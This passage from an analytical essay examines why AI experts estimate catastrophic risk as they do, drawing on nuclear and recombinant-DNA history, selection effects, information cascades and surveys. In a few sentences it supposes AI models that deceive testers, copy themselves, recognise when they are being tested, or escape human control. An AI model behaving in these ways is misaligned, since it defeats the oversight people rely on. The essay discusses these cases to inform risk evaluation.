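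The Franck Report estimated that other countries might need three or four years to overcome the American lead. The Soviet Union tested its first bomb in August 1949, four years later. This impressive forecast drew on things the scientists understood well, such as how hard each step of building a bomb was and which parts were secret. They had no comparable evidence that demonstrating the bomb would have prevented the arms race.

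The government classified the report top secret. According to CERN Courier, Compton and Oppenheimer instead advised immediate military use of the bomb. They served on a panel of four scientists, which reported that it could see no acceptable alternative but said it had no special competence in the political and military questions the bomb raised.

Leo Szilard, a member of Franck's committee, had campaigned for an American bomb in 1939 because he feared that Germany would build one. In July 1945 he and 69 colleagues in Chicago signed a petition, which never reached President Truman, asking him not to use the bomb unless Japan had refused detailed, public terms of surrender. They warned that the first country to use atomic bombs might open the way to "an era of devastation on an unimaginable scale".

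A poll of 150 scientists at the laboratory that month shows how hard it is to summarise insiders' opinions. The largest group, 46 percent, wanted a "military demonstration in Japan" followed by another chance to surrender. A further 26 percent wanted a demonstration in America with Japanese observers, and 15 percent wanted the military to use the bomb in whatever way would end the war most quickly. Some of the 46 percent may have imagined an explosion over empty land and others an attack on a military target, so readers could take the result as either support for bombing Hiroshima or opposition to it.

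Army security already had Szilard under surveillance, and his campaign did not improve his standing with the general in charge. By 1949, Oppenheimer opposed building the hydrogen bomb. According to Nautilus, the Atomic Energy Commission held his reluctance against him at a 1954 hearing, which ended with the loss of his security clearance. None of the people who asked about burning the atmosphere faced anything similar for it.

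After the war, many of the scientists campaigned openly. They founded the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*, which gave them a platform in debates on nuclear policy, as its former director recalls in *Kennette Benedict's Interview* (National Museum of Nuclear Science & History). They helped win civilian control of atomic energy in the United States but failed to win international control.

Bethe ended his 1946 article on ignition by calling atomic war an "immeasurably greater danger" than any error in the physics. Teller agreed about the source of the danger but not about what to do. He wrote to the physicist Enrico Fermi in October 1945 that the danger of the hydrogen bomb "does not lie in physical nature but in human behavior".

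The same scientist could be calm about one danger and alarmed about another. At Trinity, Fermi jokingly offered bets on whether the bomb would ignite the atmosphere. Four years later, he and Isidor Rabi called the hydrogen bomb "necessarily an evil thing considered in any light". Teller, who had raised the question of ignition, became the hydrogen bomb's leading advocate. A generally anxious or cheerful temperament can't explain Fermi's or Teller's views.

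It is still unclear whether the Chicago scientists were right to fear nuclear war. No country has used a nuclear weapon in war since 1945, but the Cold War happened only once, so we can't tell how much of that was luck. By the rule for failure-free records, 81 years without such use exclude only yearly risks above about 3.7 percent.

### What could settle the worries about AI

Alex Zhao, a researcher at OpenAI, wrote in a comment on the AI employees' petition that the Manhattan Project's scientists thought they might ignite the atmosphere but ran the test anyway, and that an arms race with China could likewise push people into taking terrible risks. He is wrong about the history, since the physicists had good reason to rule out ignition before the test. His fear about AI is closer to the concerns in the Franck Report than to the worry about ignition.

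| Worry about AI | Closest earlier case | What could settle it |
|---|---|---|
| A current model helps a novice make a dangerous virus | Recombinant DNA | Experiments that compare novices with and without the model |
| A superintelligence escapes human control | Atmospheric ignition | A theory of how such systems behave, which nobody has |
| Governments or companies neglect safety to win a race | Atomic weapons | No calculation or experiment; agreements could reduce the risk |

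The physicists could assess the risk of ignition by calculation because they could put an upper limit on the energy gained and compare it with a known energy loss. AI researchers have no equivalent of *σ* and *Q* for a system that might seek power. They also have to extrapolate upward, because superintelligence is by definition more capable than any system they have tested. Bethe trusted his result partly because the particles in heated air would have less energy than those physicists had already studied in the laboratory. He said that predictions about higher energies called for great caution, because new phenomena would certainly appear there.

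Experiments can address some of the gap. A company could test whether a model would deceive its testers or copy itself if given the chance, as Rowe and Martin tested whether their bacteria would infect mice. But K-12 stayed much the same from one laboratory to the next and could not recognise an experiment, while AI models may vary more and may be able to tell when they are being tested.

Hubinger's 10 percent estimate combines all these kinds of worry. His probability that somebody builds superintelligence within a decade depends on technical progress and on whether governments or companies hold back. His probability that it then kills everyone depends mostly on questions that no current experiment can answer, so even excellent laboratory work would probably leave much of his estimate unchanged.

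### Whether alarm belongs to the early stage

If alarm is typical of a technology's early years, it should be common among the first people to work on it and fade as evidence accumulates. Fears about recombinant DNA fit this pattern well. The fear that an atomic bomb would ignite the atmosphere fits less well, because Bethe dismissed it almost at once, before anyone had tested a bomb. The fear of nuclear war doesn't fit at all, since it grew after scientists had seen what the bomb did to Hiroshima.

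Many early experts were also calm, sometimes wrongly. In 1924 Thomas Midgley, who had discovered that lead compounds improve petrol, washed his hands in one of them in front of reporters to show it was safe. He had recently been ill with lead poisoning, and several workers making the compound had just died. Pierre Curie burned his arm with radium to study the effect, though he warned in his Nobel lecture that radium could become very dangerous in criminal hands. The nanotechnology researchers who worried early about health were only slightly more concerned than the public.

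The bomb physicists and the gene splicers could each describe specifically how harm might spread by itself. One fusion would cause the next, a bacterium would multiply, and one country's bombs would lead another to build its own. Recursive self-improvement in AI is a similar story. Lead and radium harm people roughly in proportion to their exposure, so the scientists who worked with them had less reason to imagine the end of the world. This pattern may explain early alarm better than a technology's age does, but it comes from a handful of cases, most of which are famous because somebody was alarmed.

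Nuclear power is the fairest test because we can compare early and late experts on the same technology. In 1957, when almost no reactors were operating, the experts polled by the Atomic Energy Commission already thought the worst accident extremely unlikely. If the Oregon experts ranked nuclear power as fairly safe only because it was no longer new, these earlier experts should have been much more worried.

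## Whether worried people choose to work on AI

The experts whom the Atomic Energy Commission polled in 1957 may have been calm partly because someone who expected reactors to kill thousands of people had little reason to spend a career building them. In AI safety, by contrast, fear of the technology is one of the main reasons to work on it. The two groups could therefore rate the risk of catastrophe quite differently even if neither had learned anything from its work.

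The people in a field can end up more worried than outsiders in three ways. Worried people may be more likely to enter the field, unworried people may avoid it or leave, or people may become worried after they join, through what they learn from the work or pick up from colleagues. The first two are selection effects, because they change who is in the field without changing anyone's mind, and the third is exposure.

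### How selection changes an average

Suppose 1,000 people are considering a career in AI. Twenty percent of them are worried and put the risk of catastrophe at 20 percent, while the rest put it at 1 percent, so the mean estimate is 4.8 percent. If 30 percent of the worried people and 10 percent of the others enter the field, it gains 60 worried people and 80 others. Worried people make up about 43 percent of these entrants, whose mean estimate is about 9.1 percent, nearly double that of the original group, even though nobody changed their estimate.

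Departures can add to this effect. If a quarter of the worried people and half of the unworried people later leave, 45 worried and 40 unworried people remain. The mean risk estimate rises only to about 11 percent, but the median rises from 1 percent to 20 percent because the worried are now a majority.

Selection alone doesn't make anyone more worried, however. Nobody in the example puts the risk above 20 percent, and the field would have no worried members if none of the candidates had been worried beforehand.

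### What safety specialists believe

In February 2026, leaders of work on AI safety and other threats to humanity's survival answered a survey before the Summit on Existential Security, and 59 let the organisers publish their answers. These 59 put the chance of human extinction or permanent disempowerment before 2100 at a median of 25 percent and a mean of 34 percent. The lowest estimate was 5 percent, the same as the median among published AI researchers in 2023.

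The organisers cautioned that people who attend such a meeting have probably already concluded that these risks deserve attention. One critic objected that the invitations had favoured people with particular views. Another pointed out that people who worry about AI's present harms often call themselves AI ethicists and would be unlikely to attend. The 59 answers are therefore a poor guide even to the views of all those who study the dangers of AI.

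Self-selection would not have to be extreme to produce the summit's high estimates. In the 2024 round of ESPAI, 26 percent of published researchers gave extinction or disempowerment at least a 25 percent chance, compared with about half of the summit's respondents. If all safety leaders came from the population that ESPAI surveys, researchers with such high estimates would need to be only about 2.8 times as likely as their colleagues to become safety leaders (74 ÷ 26). Many leaders come from elsewhere, so the figure is only a rough guide, but worry about AI could plausibly affect career choices that much.

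An earlier survey of researchers in AI safety and governance found less alarm. Carlier, Clarke and Schuett sent questions to 135 researchers in August 2020, and 75 replied, as they report in *Survey on AI existential risk scenarios*. The median estimate of the chance of an existential catastrophe due to AI was 10 percent and the mean was 23 percent, according to a co-author's comment in *Existential risk from AI survey results*. The definition of existential catastrophe covered extinction and any permanent, drastic loss of humanity's potential, and it included catastrophes caused by war or misuse.

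Individual estimates of the risk ranged from 0.1 to 100 percent, according to Astral Codex Ten's *Updated Look At Long-Term AI Risks*. Some respondents evidently chose the field for reasons other than thinking disaster likely. Someone who cares deeply about future generations might spend a career trying to prevent even a one-in-a-thousand chance of losing them. To the extent that people join for this reason, the field selects for how much they care about a catastrophe, which need not raise their estimates of its probability.

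Estimates also depend on which safety specialists answer. In 2021 Rob Bensinger of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) got 44 responses to a survey of people who work on long-term AI risk. The median estimate was 30 percent for a narrower danger, AI systems that don't do what the people deploying them intended. The mean was 80 percent among respondents from MIRI and about 21 percent among those from OpenAI, although only five people said they worked at MIRI. MIRI may attract people who are already pessimistic, or they may become so while working there.

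Answers from MIRI's staff don't account for most of the difference from the 2020 survey. When Bensinger left out everyone who worked there or gave no employer, the median was still 26 percent. The 2020 survey's format may have contributed, because Carlier, Clarke and Schuett offered fourteen answers below 10 percent and only two above 90, which could have made low answers seem more normal.

### Founders who were worried beforehand

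Fear of superintelligence is older than the frontier AI companies. *From Turing's Speculations to an Academic Discipline*, a history of the field, describes how online communities and research centres took up the subject in the 2000s, focusing on the researchers Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nick Bostrom.

Some founders of AI companies wrote about the danger before starting them. Shane Legg, who co-founded DeepMind in 2010, argued in his 2008 doctoral thesis that a superintelligent machine would come close to absolute power, and that careful preparation might avert disaster. In February 2015, ten months before OpenAI's launch, Sam Altman wrote on his blog that superhuman machine intelligence was probably the greatest threat to humanity's continued existence. In OpenAI's milder launch announcement, its founders wrote that human-level AI could do enormous damage if people built or used it incorrectly.

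Legg and Altman both wrote about their worries before they worked at their companies, so nothing they saw there can have caused those worries. The cause is harder to establish for Anthropic's founders. In a 2023 statement of its views on safety, the company said they had expected AI to matter perhaps as much as the industrial revolution and had not been confident that it would go well. But they had previously worked at OpenAI on some of the most capable models of the time, so their concern could have come from that work.

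People who fear a technology don't usually found companies to build it. One reason to do so is the belief that somebody will build superintelligence anyway, so it had better be somebody careful. This belief also gives worried people a reason to join a frontier company, while those who reject it have a reason to stay away. The companies therefore attract worried people who think taking part will help, rather than worried people in general.

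### Believers and doubters in nuclear engineering

If selection made nuclear experts calm, newcomers to the industry should already have been calmer than the public. A Belgian study, *The differences in perception of radiological risks* (2015), gives some support to this. It compared new and experienced employees in the nuclear sector with members of the public. Both groups of employees rated medical X-rays as riskier than an accident at a nuclear installation, while people who had no experience with radiation rated the accident as riskier.

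The new employees can't have learned this from years of work, though they may have learned it while studying for the job. The study also found that people with more experience of radiation saw less risk in it, so experience may have lowered their fear further.

Worried people may also leave a field they already work in. *Risk perception among nuclear power plant personnel* reports a survey of 428 employees of one plant, who thought a serious accident less likely than the public did. Employees who thought a serious accident more likely were also less committed to their employer. Less committed employees may be more likely to leave, but the survey did not track whether they did.

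Some doubters leave publicly. On 2 February 1976 three engineers, Gregory Minor, Richard Hubbard and Dale Bridenbaugh, resigned from General Electric's nuclear division in San Jose, California. Minor had been responsible for designing many safety and control systems, and Hubbard had designed control rooms. Time's *The San Jose Three* reports that all three planned to campaign for a ballot measure to curb new reactors in the state. In his resignation letter, Minor (1976) called reactors and nuclear weapons "a serious danger to the future of all life on this planet".

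That is as strong as anything Coxon wrote when he resigned from Anthropic. A few nuclear insiders did fear a catastrophe from their own industry, but they stopped being insiders when they said so, and a survey of General Electric's engineers a month later would have missed all three.

The men's reasons were mixed. Minor told reporters that the 1975 fire at the Browns Ferry plant had shaken him because he had thought the safety systems were more than adequate. He and his colleagues were also upset by American plans to sell reactors abroad and by India's test of an atomic bomb. Yet Minor wrote in his letter that the dangers of radioactivity had concerned him since his earliest days at Hanford, so some of his worry dated from the start of his career. All three also belonged to the Creative Initiative Foundation, a group that taught reverence for life, and Bridenbaugh admitted that its classes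 might have "sensitized" them to the hazards.

General Electric replied that hundreds of people in the industry remained convinced that reactors could operate safely. That was no doubt true, but if doubters tend to leave, most of those who remain will be believers whether or not reactors are safe. However, losing three people among hundreds barely changes the average opinion. Departures could explain much of the industry's calm only if many more doubters left without publicity.

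Others did leave around that time, including Robert Pollard, an engineer at the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, who had resigned in January over reactor safety. The commission's chairman first heard about it from a television reporter, according to the commission's *NRC Investigates Employee's Allegations* (1976). Most of Pollard's former colleagues were much less worried. A federal audit, *Need for Additional Improvements*, found that almost 97 percent of the commission's reviewers thought plant designs were adequate or more cautious than necessary. But a large majority also thought that some important safety items went unreviewed or that they had too little time.

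The commission asked its safety advisers whether Pollard and the General Electric engineers had raised any issue the advisers did not know about. At a hearing that March, Gail Ross of General Electric said they had raised nothing new. The transcript, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Working Group No. 4* (1976), also records his colleague Ron Engel acknowledging that in six of the 20 plants it had inspected, the company had found cracks in a part that distributes cooling water, though he argued that they posed no safety problem. The engineers who left and those who stayed agreed about the facts but disagreed about how much the cracks mattered. Selection could easily produce such a disagreement, because people can leave over a judgment without knowing anything their colleagues don't.

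Bridenbaugh's case is a reason not to assume that the people who stay are the better judges. He was responsible for the safety of the Mark I containment, the structure meant to hold in radioactive material if a core melts. He concluded that nobody had shown it could withstand the forces of an accident, and he tried to get the company and regulators to act before he resigned, according to *In Memoriam*, a tribute by Committee to Bridge the Gap, which campaigned with him. Fukushima's reactors had the same design, according to Good Morning America's *Mark 1 Nuclear Reactor Design Caused GE Scientist To Quit In Protest* (2011). Containments failed at three of them in 2011. The weakness he identified may not have caused those failures, but his general worry about the design was reasonable.

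### Published researchers and company staff

Self-selection by worried people explains the high risk estimates of safety specialists better than those of published AI researchers in general. Most people who write papers on computer vision or robotics did not choose the subject because they feared extinction, and too few of ESPAI's respondents are safety specialists to explain the survey's median risk estimate.

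An older comparison supports the same conclusion. According to Astral Codex Ten's summary of the survey that Müller and Bostrom ran in 2012–2014, people in philosophy of AI and other speculative fields put the chance of an existential catastrophe at around 20 percent, while ordinary technical researchers put it at around 7 percent. The estimate from people who had chosen to think about AI's distant future was nearly three times as high. But even 7 percent is high for people who had not made that choice, and the tendency of worried people to choose such work does little to explain it.

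Published researchers may have been drawn to AI by a different belief, that it will become very powerful, which also makes catastrophe easier to imagine. Suppose half of all students expect slow progress and half expect rapid progress, and all of them accept LEAP's median estimates of the chance of catastrophe by 2100, which are 2 percent if progress is slow and 10 percent if it is rapid. The students' mean estimate is then 6 percent. If those who expect rapid progress are three times as likely to go into AI, they make up three-quarters of the field, and its mean is 8 percent. This sort of selection could raise a field's average estimate a little, but it can't raise it from almost zero to 10 percent.

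If worry had brought most researchers to AI, then as the field grew, newcomers who came for the salaries and excitement should have lowered its risk estimates. But ESPAI's median risk estimate did not fall between 2016 and 2024. This is only mild evidence against selection by worry, because something else could have raised estimates while newcomers lowered them.

Frontier companies lie somewhere in between. Their safety teams recruit people who are worried about AI, but an engineer with no such fear can join for the pay or the research and has no reason to leave. Departures such as Coxon's also weaken the explanation, since each worried person who resigns lowers the average level of worry among the remaining staff. Selection could therefore easily explain why Hubinger works at Anthropic, but if many of the engineers who train the models share his estimate, as Coxon claimed, selection is a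 weaker explanation for their views.

### Following the same people

To tell whether worried people choose to work on AI or working on AI makes people worried, researchers would have to question students before they choose a field and keep questioning them for years, including those who leave AI or never enter it.

| Cause | What their answers would show |
|---|---|
| Entry | Future safety researchers are already more worried than their classmates |
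| Exit | People who later leave are less worried than colleagues who stay |
| Exposure | The same person becomes more worried after joining |

Suppose the candidates' mean is 4.8 percent, as in the earlier example, and the field's mean ten years later is 12 percent. The researchers look up the answers the field's current members gave as students, which average 9.1 percent. Selection then accounts for 4.3 of the 7.2 points between the candidates and the field, and changes of mind account for the other 2.9.

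No study seems to have followed AI researchers from before they entered the field. LEAP surveys the same people repeatedly, but they were already experts when they joined the panel. The closest substitute is a survey by Carlier, Clarke and Schuett that relied on respondents' memories. In it, 69 percent recalled lowering their estimate, since their first year in the field, for a scenario in which a single hostile AI system quickly becomes capable of taking over the world.

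The survey result is some evidence against exposure as the main cause, because if work on AI safety steadily made people more afraid, fewer of them should have become less afraid of the field's most famous danger. But they may have moved their fears to other scenarios, as *Survey on AI existential risk scenarios* suggests, and people often misremember what they used to believe. Anyone who had stopped being afraid might also have left the field and so never received the survey. The result also dates from 2020, so it can't show how later advances in AI affected people.

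### Choosing a field because of its danger

People who study a danger because they fear it may be right to fear it. If a geologist studies volcanoes because one threatens her home town, her motive doesn't make her wrong about the threat. Similarly, many AI safety researchers changed careers after reading an argument that convinced them. Dismissing their conclusion because they reached it before taking the job would repeat the genetic fallacy.

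Selection changes what an outsider can infer from a group's average. In the worked example, the mean estimate was 4.8 percent among candidates and 9.1 percent among those who entered the field. An outsider who wanted to learn from everyone who had considered the question should use the lower figure, because it includes the people who weren't convinced and went elsewhere. In practice those people are hard to find, because someone who reads about AI risk for a month, decides it is exaggerated and becomes an accountant won't appear in a survey of safety leaders.

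The same correction applies to nuclear engineers' calm, since their average leaves out people who thought reactors too dangerous to build. An outsider who discounts the 25 percent median from the summit for this reason should also discount the reassurance of the hundreds who stayed at General Electric. In both cases, she would do better to examine the arguments that led people to enter or leave the field.

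## Whether concern spreads through research communities

Researchers who join an AI company or a safety group unworried may become worried because of the people around them. Coxon based his claim that AI's builders fear it on what his colleagues had told him. If worry spreads this way, a thousand worried researchers may have no more evidence between them than the first few had.

Private evidence is only one possible reason the new employee in the earlier example went from 1 to 10 percent in a year. She may have learned a good argument from a colleague and checked it herself. She may have deferred to a team leader she respects, whose reasons she could not assess. She may have conformed, saying 10 percent because colleagues would disapprove if she said 1. Or she may have joined an information cascade, in which people follow earlier judgments and stop adding their own evidence. An outsider learns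 a lot from her new figure if she checked the argument, and nothing if she only wanted to fit in.

Deference can be rational. *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* cites a theorem by Robert Aumann, which implies that perfectly rational people who start from the same probabilities can't go on disagreeing once their current probabilities are common knowledge among them. Real researchers start from different probabilities, so the theorem doesn't imply that a newcomer should adopt her team leader's estimate. Still, she would be foolish to ignore a well-informed colleague. If she defers to a team leader who has also deferred to someone, outsiders who count both opinions as independent will overestimate the evidence.

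### How a cascade starts

The economists Sushil Bikhchandani, David Hirshleifer and Ivo Welch showed in 1992 how sensible people can copy one another's mistakes. In a version of their model adapted to AI, researchers take turns declaring AI "dangerous" or "safe", and the two possibilities are equally likely before anyone sees evidence. Each researcher has private evidence that is right 60 percent of the time and hears the earlier declarations, but not the evidence behind them.

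1. The first researcher has only her own evidence, so she declares what it indicates. Suppose she says "dangerous".
2. If the second researcher's evidence also indicates danger, she says "dangerous". If it indicates safety, the two pieces of evidence cancel out and she tosses a coin. Suppose she too says "dangerous".
3. The third researcher's evidence indicates safety, but that only cancels out the first researcher's. The second researcher probably had evidence of danger, although she may have tossed a coin, so the third says "dangerous" against her own evidence.
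4. The fourth researcher knows that the third would have said "dangerous" whatever her evidence was. She has learned nothing from the third declaration, so she faces the same choice and makes it the same way, as does everyone after her.

Researchers in this model are honest and don't fear disapproval, yet a cascade always starts eventually, and it settles on the wrong answer about 37 percent of the time. The first researcher alone would be wrong 40 percent of the time, so the group is only slightly more accurate than one person. If a hundred researchers pooled their evidence, they would be wrong only about 2 percent of the time.

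Cascades are also fragile. Even after a hundred people have said "dangerous", a newcomer whose evidence is right 70 percent of the time should trust that evidence over all of them.

AI researchers usually give more than a one-word verdict. If each researcher in the model announced an exact probability, the next could work out the evidence behind it, and this kind of cascade would not form. Sharing p(doom) figures is therefore a good habit, but listeners have to know whether a figure already includes other people's opinions. The interviewer for *Big Picture AI Safety* (2024) asked safety researchers to answer from their own model of the world and avoid deferring to others, but few published estimates come with that instruction.

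### One argument counted three times

Suppose someone thinks the chance of catastrophe is 1 percent, or odds of 1 to 99, and then reads an argument she finds convincing. If the argument is ten times as likely to look convincing when catastrophe is coming as when it is not, her odds become 10 to 99, a probability of about 9 percent.

She then hears the same argument in a talk and again from a colleague. If she treats the three encounters as independent evidence, she multiplies her odds by 10 three times. They become 1,000 to 99, a probability of about 91 percent. Her estimate was 9 percent after the first encounter, and she has learned nothing new since.

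If the colleague looked for mistakes in the argument and found none, his support should raise her estimate somewhat. But it should raise it much less than a new argument of the same strength would, because it is evidence only that the argument passed one more check.

Readers could make the same error with the public warnings of September 2026. Coxon reported what his colleagues believed, and then people from the same companies confirmed it under their own names. If Hubinger was one of the colleagues Coxon meant, a reader who treats the two men's statements as independent evidence counts Hubinger's opinion twice.

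### The culture of AI safety research

*Field building and the epistemic culture of AI safety* (Ahmed et al., 2024) describes how concern could spread. It studies an "epistemic community", a group with shared values and ways of producing knowledge. The community's ideas come partly from effective altruism, a movement that looks for the most effective ways to do good, and longtermism, which gives great moral weight to the distant future.

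They analysed four parts of this community's life: online forums and career advice, AI forecasting, research papers, and prize competitions. They use an imaginary computer science student to show how these parts work together. She joins a student group, reads Bostrom's book *Superintelligence*, follows the forums and takes a job building language models. In her spare time she reads safety papers posted on the same forums. The community has influenced what she reads, where she works and whose research she trusts.

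*Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* (2026) draws on this study to warn of an intellectual monoculture, citing close networks, shared jargon and heavy reliance on trust and reputation. It proposes that researchers publish their work in a form outsiders can check. Transformer's *The perils of AI safety's insularity* similarly suggests that safety researchers escaped academia's problems but may have lost some of its strengths by building their own intellectual world.

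Researchers have shared funders as well as forums. An estimate cited in *An Overview of the AI Safety Funding Situation* puts the AI safety field's total spending in 2017 at only about $9 million. According to *A genealogy of AI safety*, it was a "one-donor field" until government money overtook philanthropy around 2023. A dominant donor can make a view common by funding people who already hold it, without changing anyone's mind. Researchers who want another grant may also avoid voicing doubts about that view.

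If dependence on one donor had kept the field worried, its risk estimates should have fallen as governments took over the funding. There is no clear sign that they fell. Safety leaders still gave a median estimate of 25 percent in February 2026, but no survey has followed the same people through the change in funding.

All this is good evidence that ideas about AI risk can spread in many ways, but it doesn't measure how much those ideas raised anyone's estimate of the risk. Climatologists also share conferences, funders and jargon, but they would probably agree about the climate even if they had never met, because they could all consult the same temperature records.

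### A Harvard audience before and after

The Harvard survey mentioned earlier also measured how opinions changed during the event on 11 March 2026. Nate Soares, the president of MIRI, spoke for about 13 minutes on the argument of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, his book with Yudkowsky. Greg Kestin, who teaches physics at Harvard, then questioned him for about 35 minutes and raised counterarguments, and the audience asked questions afterwards. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* compares the anonymous answers of 89 people who completed a survey before and after the event.

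The median estimate of extinction or severe disempowerment rose from the 40–60 percent range to the 60–80 percent range. The mean rose much less, from 50.5 to 56.9 percent. Most people gave the same answer both times, while 29 raised their estimates and 6 lowered them. Of the 15 people who had previously heard only a little about the subject, nine raised their estimates and none lowered them. Of the ten self-described experts, none raised their estimates and two lowered them.

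An hour of argument can therefore raise people's estimates, especially those of newcomers, at least briefly. But the average effect was small. The change in the mean corresponds to multiplying the odds by about 1.3, which would raise an estimate of 1 percent to only 1.3 percent.

The audience was self-selected, and half of the roughly 180 people there are missing from the comparison. Soares also co-wrote the study of his own talk. Without a comparison group of people who read the same arguments by themselves, nobody can tell how much of the effect came from the arguments and how much from sitting among people who found them convincing.

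Before the event, people who knew a lot about AI risk gave estimates similar to those of people who knew little. This is evidence against the idea that long exposure steadily makes people more afraid, although newcomers who were already worried may have been especially keen to attend.

### 241 answers that agree

Language models are an extreme case of agreement without independence. In November 2026 Kauk put ESPAI's standard extinction question to 241 models from 33 developers. The median answer was 10.0 percent. The middle 90 percent of answers ran from 3.5 to 15.8 percent, compared with 0 to 70 percent for the researchers.

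The 241 answers are not independent measurements of the danger, because developers train the models on overlapping collections of text, including news reports of what experts think. If the answers were independent, their average would have a margin of error of only about 0.6 percentage points, which is absurdly small. Eighteen percent of the explanations that came with the answers referred to surveys, experts, forecasters or similar sources. Kauk concludes that the answers probably reflect human writing and choices made in training, and warns that AI systems may convey a consensus that humans don't have.

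More expensive models tended to give higher estimates, from about 7 percent for the cheapest to 13 percent for the most expensive. If price roughly tracks ability, more capable models may be drawing on something besides an average of published opinion. But newer models did not give higher estimates than older ones, though they agreed more closely with each other, which could be because they share more training data.

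A formula shows how quickly shared sources reduce the value of a crowd. If the errors in every pair of opinions have a correlation of *ρ*, averaging *n* opinions reduces error only as much as averaging this many independent ones:

*n* / (1 + (*n* − 1)*ρ*).

If the respondents' errors had a correlation of 0.5, the 241 answers would be worth about two independent opinions. Even with a correlation of 0.1, the answers from ESPAI's 1,580 respondents would be worth only about ten. Nobody knows the true correlation in either case, because measuring the errors requires knowing the right answer.

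The researchers' disagreement is some evidence that they haven't all copied one another, but some could still be repeating a familiar number. The ESPAI respondents who had barely thought about superhuman AI gave a median of 5 percent. They can't have got that figure from years among worried colleagues, but some may have seen it in reports of earlier rounds.

### Months of debate and little movement

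In the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament (XPT), AI experts and less worried superforecasters argued for months and had incentives to persuade each other, yet their views barely converged. This suggests that concern does not spread very easily from worried people to unworried ones.

Some readers thought the participants had not engaged with the arguments deeply enough. One participant, Peter McCluskey, admitted that he had spent so much time on LessWrong, a forum where many people worry about AI, that he had mostly forgotten that smart people saw recent AI advances as hype, and he had not prepared a case against that view.

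The Forecasting Research Institute's collaboration between 11 concerned participants and 11 sceptics, mentioned earlier, was partly a response to this complaint. Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, in *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, describe how the two groups spent eight weeks in April and May 2023 debating online, questioning outside experts and holding one-to-one video calls in which each person had to summarise the other's view. The sceptics also read a series of essays making the case for concern. These were the estimates of an AI-caused existential catastrophe by 2100:

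| Group | Median hours spent | Median at start | Median at end | Moved up | Moved down |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Concerned | 31 | 25% | 20% | 0 | 6 |
| Sceptics | 80 | 0.10% | 0.12% | 5 | 4 |

(A sixth sceptic's figure rose only because of a typing error in the original.)

The concerned participants' estimates moved little, and mostly for reasons other than persuasion. Three of the six who lowered their estimates cited how governments and the public had begun to respond to AI after GPT-4's release. Both groups could summarise the opposing arguments well, so misunderstanding is a poor explanation for the deadlock.

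Such stubbornness is common in adversarial collaborations like this one. *Reflections on adversarial collaboration from the adversaries* asked past participants whether anyone had changed their mind. About 34 percent reported some change, 24 percent none, and 41 percent said it was complicated.

The 2023 debate is strong evidence that concern doesn't spread easily to people with settled opposing views. The sceptics studied the arguments for about 80 hours and hardly changed their views, which also counts against the idea that the arguments alone should convince any careful reader.

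But we can learn much less from the debate about how people first form their views. The organisers chose participants because they disagreed strongly, while the people whose views changed most at Harvard were newcomers. A student who joins a safety group is more like those newcomers than like a superforecaster who has already published her reasons for doubt.

People may also listen mainly to their own side. Rosenberg and colleagues found that each group would find it highly informative to learn whether its own peers had changed their minds. They think this is probably because participants would take such a change as a sign of surprising new evidence, rather than because they would want to fit in. Relying on trusted colleagues in this way is sensible, but it can start a cascade if those colleagues are also relying on one another.

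### Calm can spread too

All of this applies to reassurance as well as alarm. Suppose an engineer begins with a 10 percent estimate, or odds of 1 to 9, and reads a safety study that justifies dividing her odds by 10. Her estimate falls to about 1.1 percent. If she then hears two colleagues repeat the study's conclusion and treats each as independent evidence of the same strength, her estimate falls to about one in 9,000.

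Nuclear engineers in the 1970s could easily have made this mistake. Many relied on Rasmussen's reactor study, so a hundred engineers who cited its figures were all repeating the same calculation. They also shared employers and training, much as AI safety researchers share forums and funders.

Some AI researchers may be calm for similar reasons. Field found that the experts in his survey fell into two clusters, those who saw AI as a controllable tool and those who saw it as an uncontrollable agent. The less concerned experts, who tended to know less about AI safety, may have picked up their colleagues' dismissal of the subject without examining it, or they may have heard enough to decide that it wasn't worth their time. The academic who told interviewers that talk of self-improving AI can make a colleague look like a crackpot was describing pressure to conform that discourages concern.

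Superforecasters are a community too. In the 2023 debate, the sceptics tended to start by assuming that the world usually changes slowly, and they distrusted long theoretical arguments. These habits have worked well for superforecasters on questions about the next year or two. But if they fail for superintelligence, they will fail for most superforecasters at once, so the sceptics' agreement on very low risk estimates is weaker evidence than eleven independent judgments would be.

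Each side tends to explain the other's beliefs psychologically. *Why They Disagree* (2025), which breaks down speakers' arguments about AI risk into chains of reasoning, records one speaker who compared belief in doom to a religious error and two who blamed fiction and culture for the fear. Six speakers blamed complacency and denial for delays in making AI safe. These explanations are all weak without evidence that would have been different if the other side were right.

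### How to tell contagion from common evidence

Agreement alone can't distinguish contagion from common evidence, because two researchers may agree after talking to each other or after separately watching the same model fail a test. Experiments that vary one influence at a time could do better:

| Why a researcher is worried | Experiment | Result to expect |
|---|---|---|
| She learned a good argument | Show similar people the argument without saying who believes it | Their estimates rise |
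| She deferred | Name respected believers but leave out their argument | Estimates rise anyway |
| She conformed | Ask her in front of colleagues, then anonymously | Her anonymous estimate is lower |
| She joined a cascade | Show her that earlier believers mostly copied one another | Her estimate falls |

Several of these could be true of the same person. If people raise their estimates after reading an unsigned argument, that shows only that the argument is persuasive, so someone still has to check whether it is correct.

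A safety fellowship with more qualified applicants than places could choose among them by lottery and survey them all a year later. With random selection, any difference between fellows and rejected applicants would come from the fellowship, not from worried people being more likely to apply. Randomly assigning fellows to more and less worried mentors would show whether the fellows' risk estimates drift towards those of their mentors. But mentors also pass on arguments, so the organisers would need to ask fellows for their reasons and check whether those had changed along with their estimates.

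The timing of changes in risk estimates could also help show whether concern spreads by contact. In July 2026, OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face break-in, and the news reached economists, superforecasters and company staff at almost the same time. If people respond mainly to shared evidence, estimates in all these groups should have moved within weeks, even among people with no worried colleagues. If concern spreads mainly by contact, estimates should have risen first among people who work with worried colleagues and only later elsewhere. The Forecasting Research Institute already surveys the same LEAP panel repeatedly, so it would mainly need to ask members how worried their closest colleagues are.

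## Whether warnings of catastrophe serve the industry

A researcher who caught her fear from colleagues would at least mean what she said. Many critics suspect that AI companies have colder reasons to talk about the end of the world, and they usually call such talk hype. The word covers four different accusations:

1. Warnings advertise, because a product that could end civilisation must be very powerful.
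2. Warnings invite rules that established companies can afford and their rivals can't.
3. Warnings draw attention away from the harm AI does now, such as biased decisions and surveillance.
4. The people who issue the warnings don't believe them.

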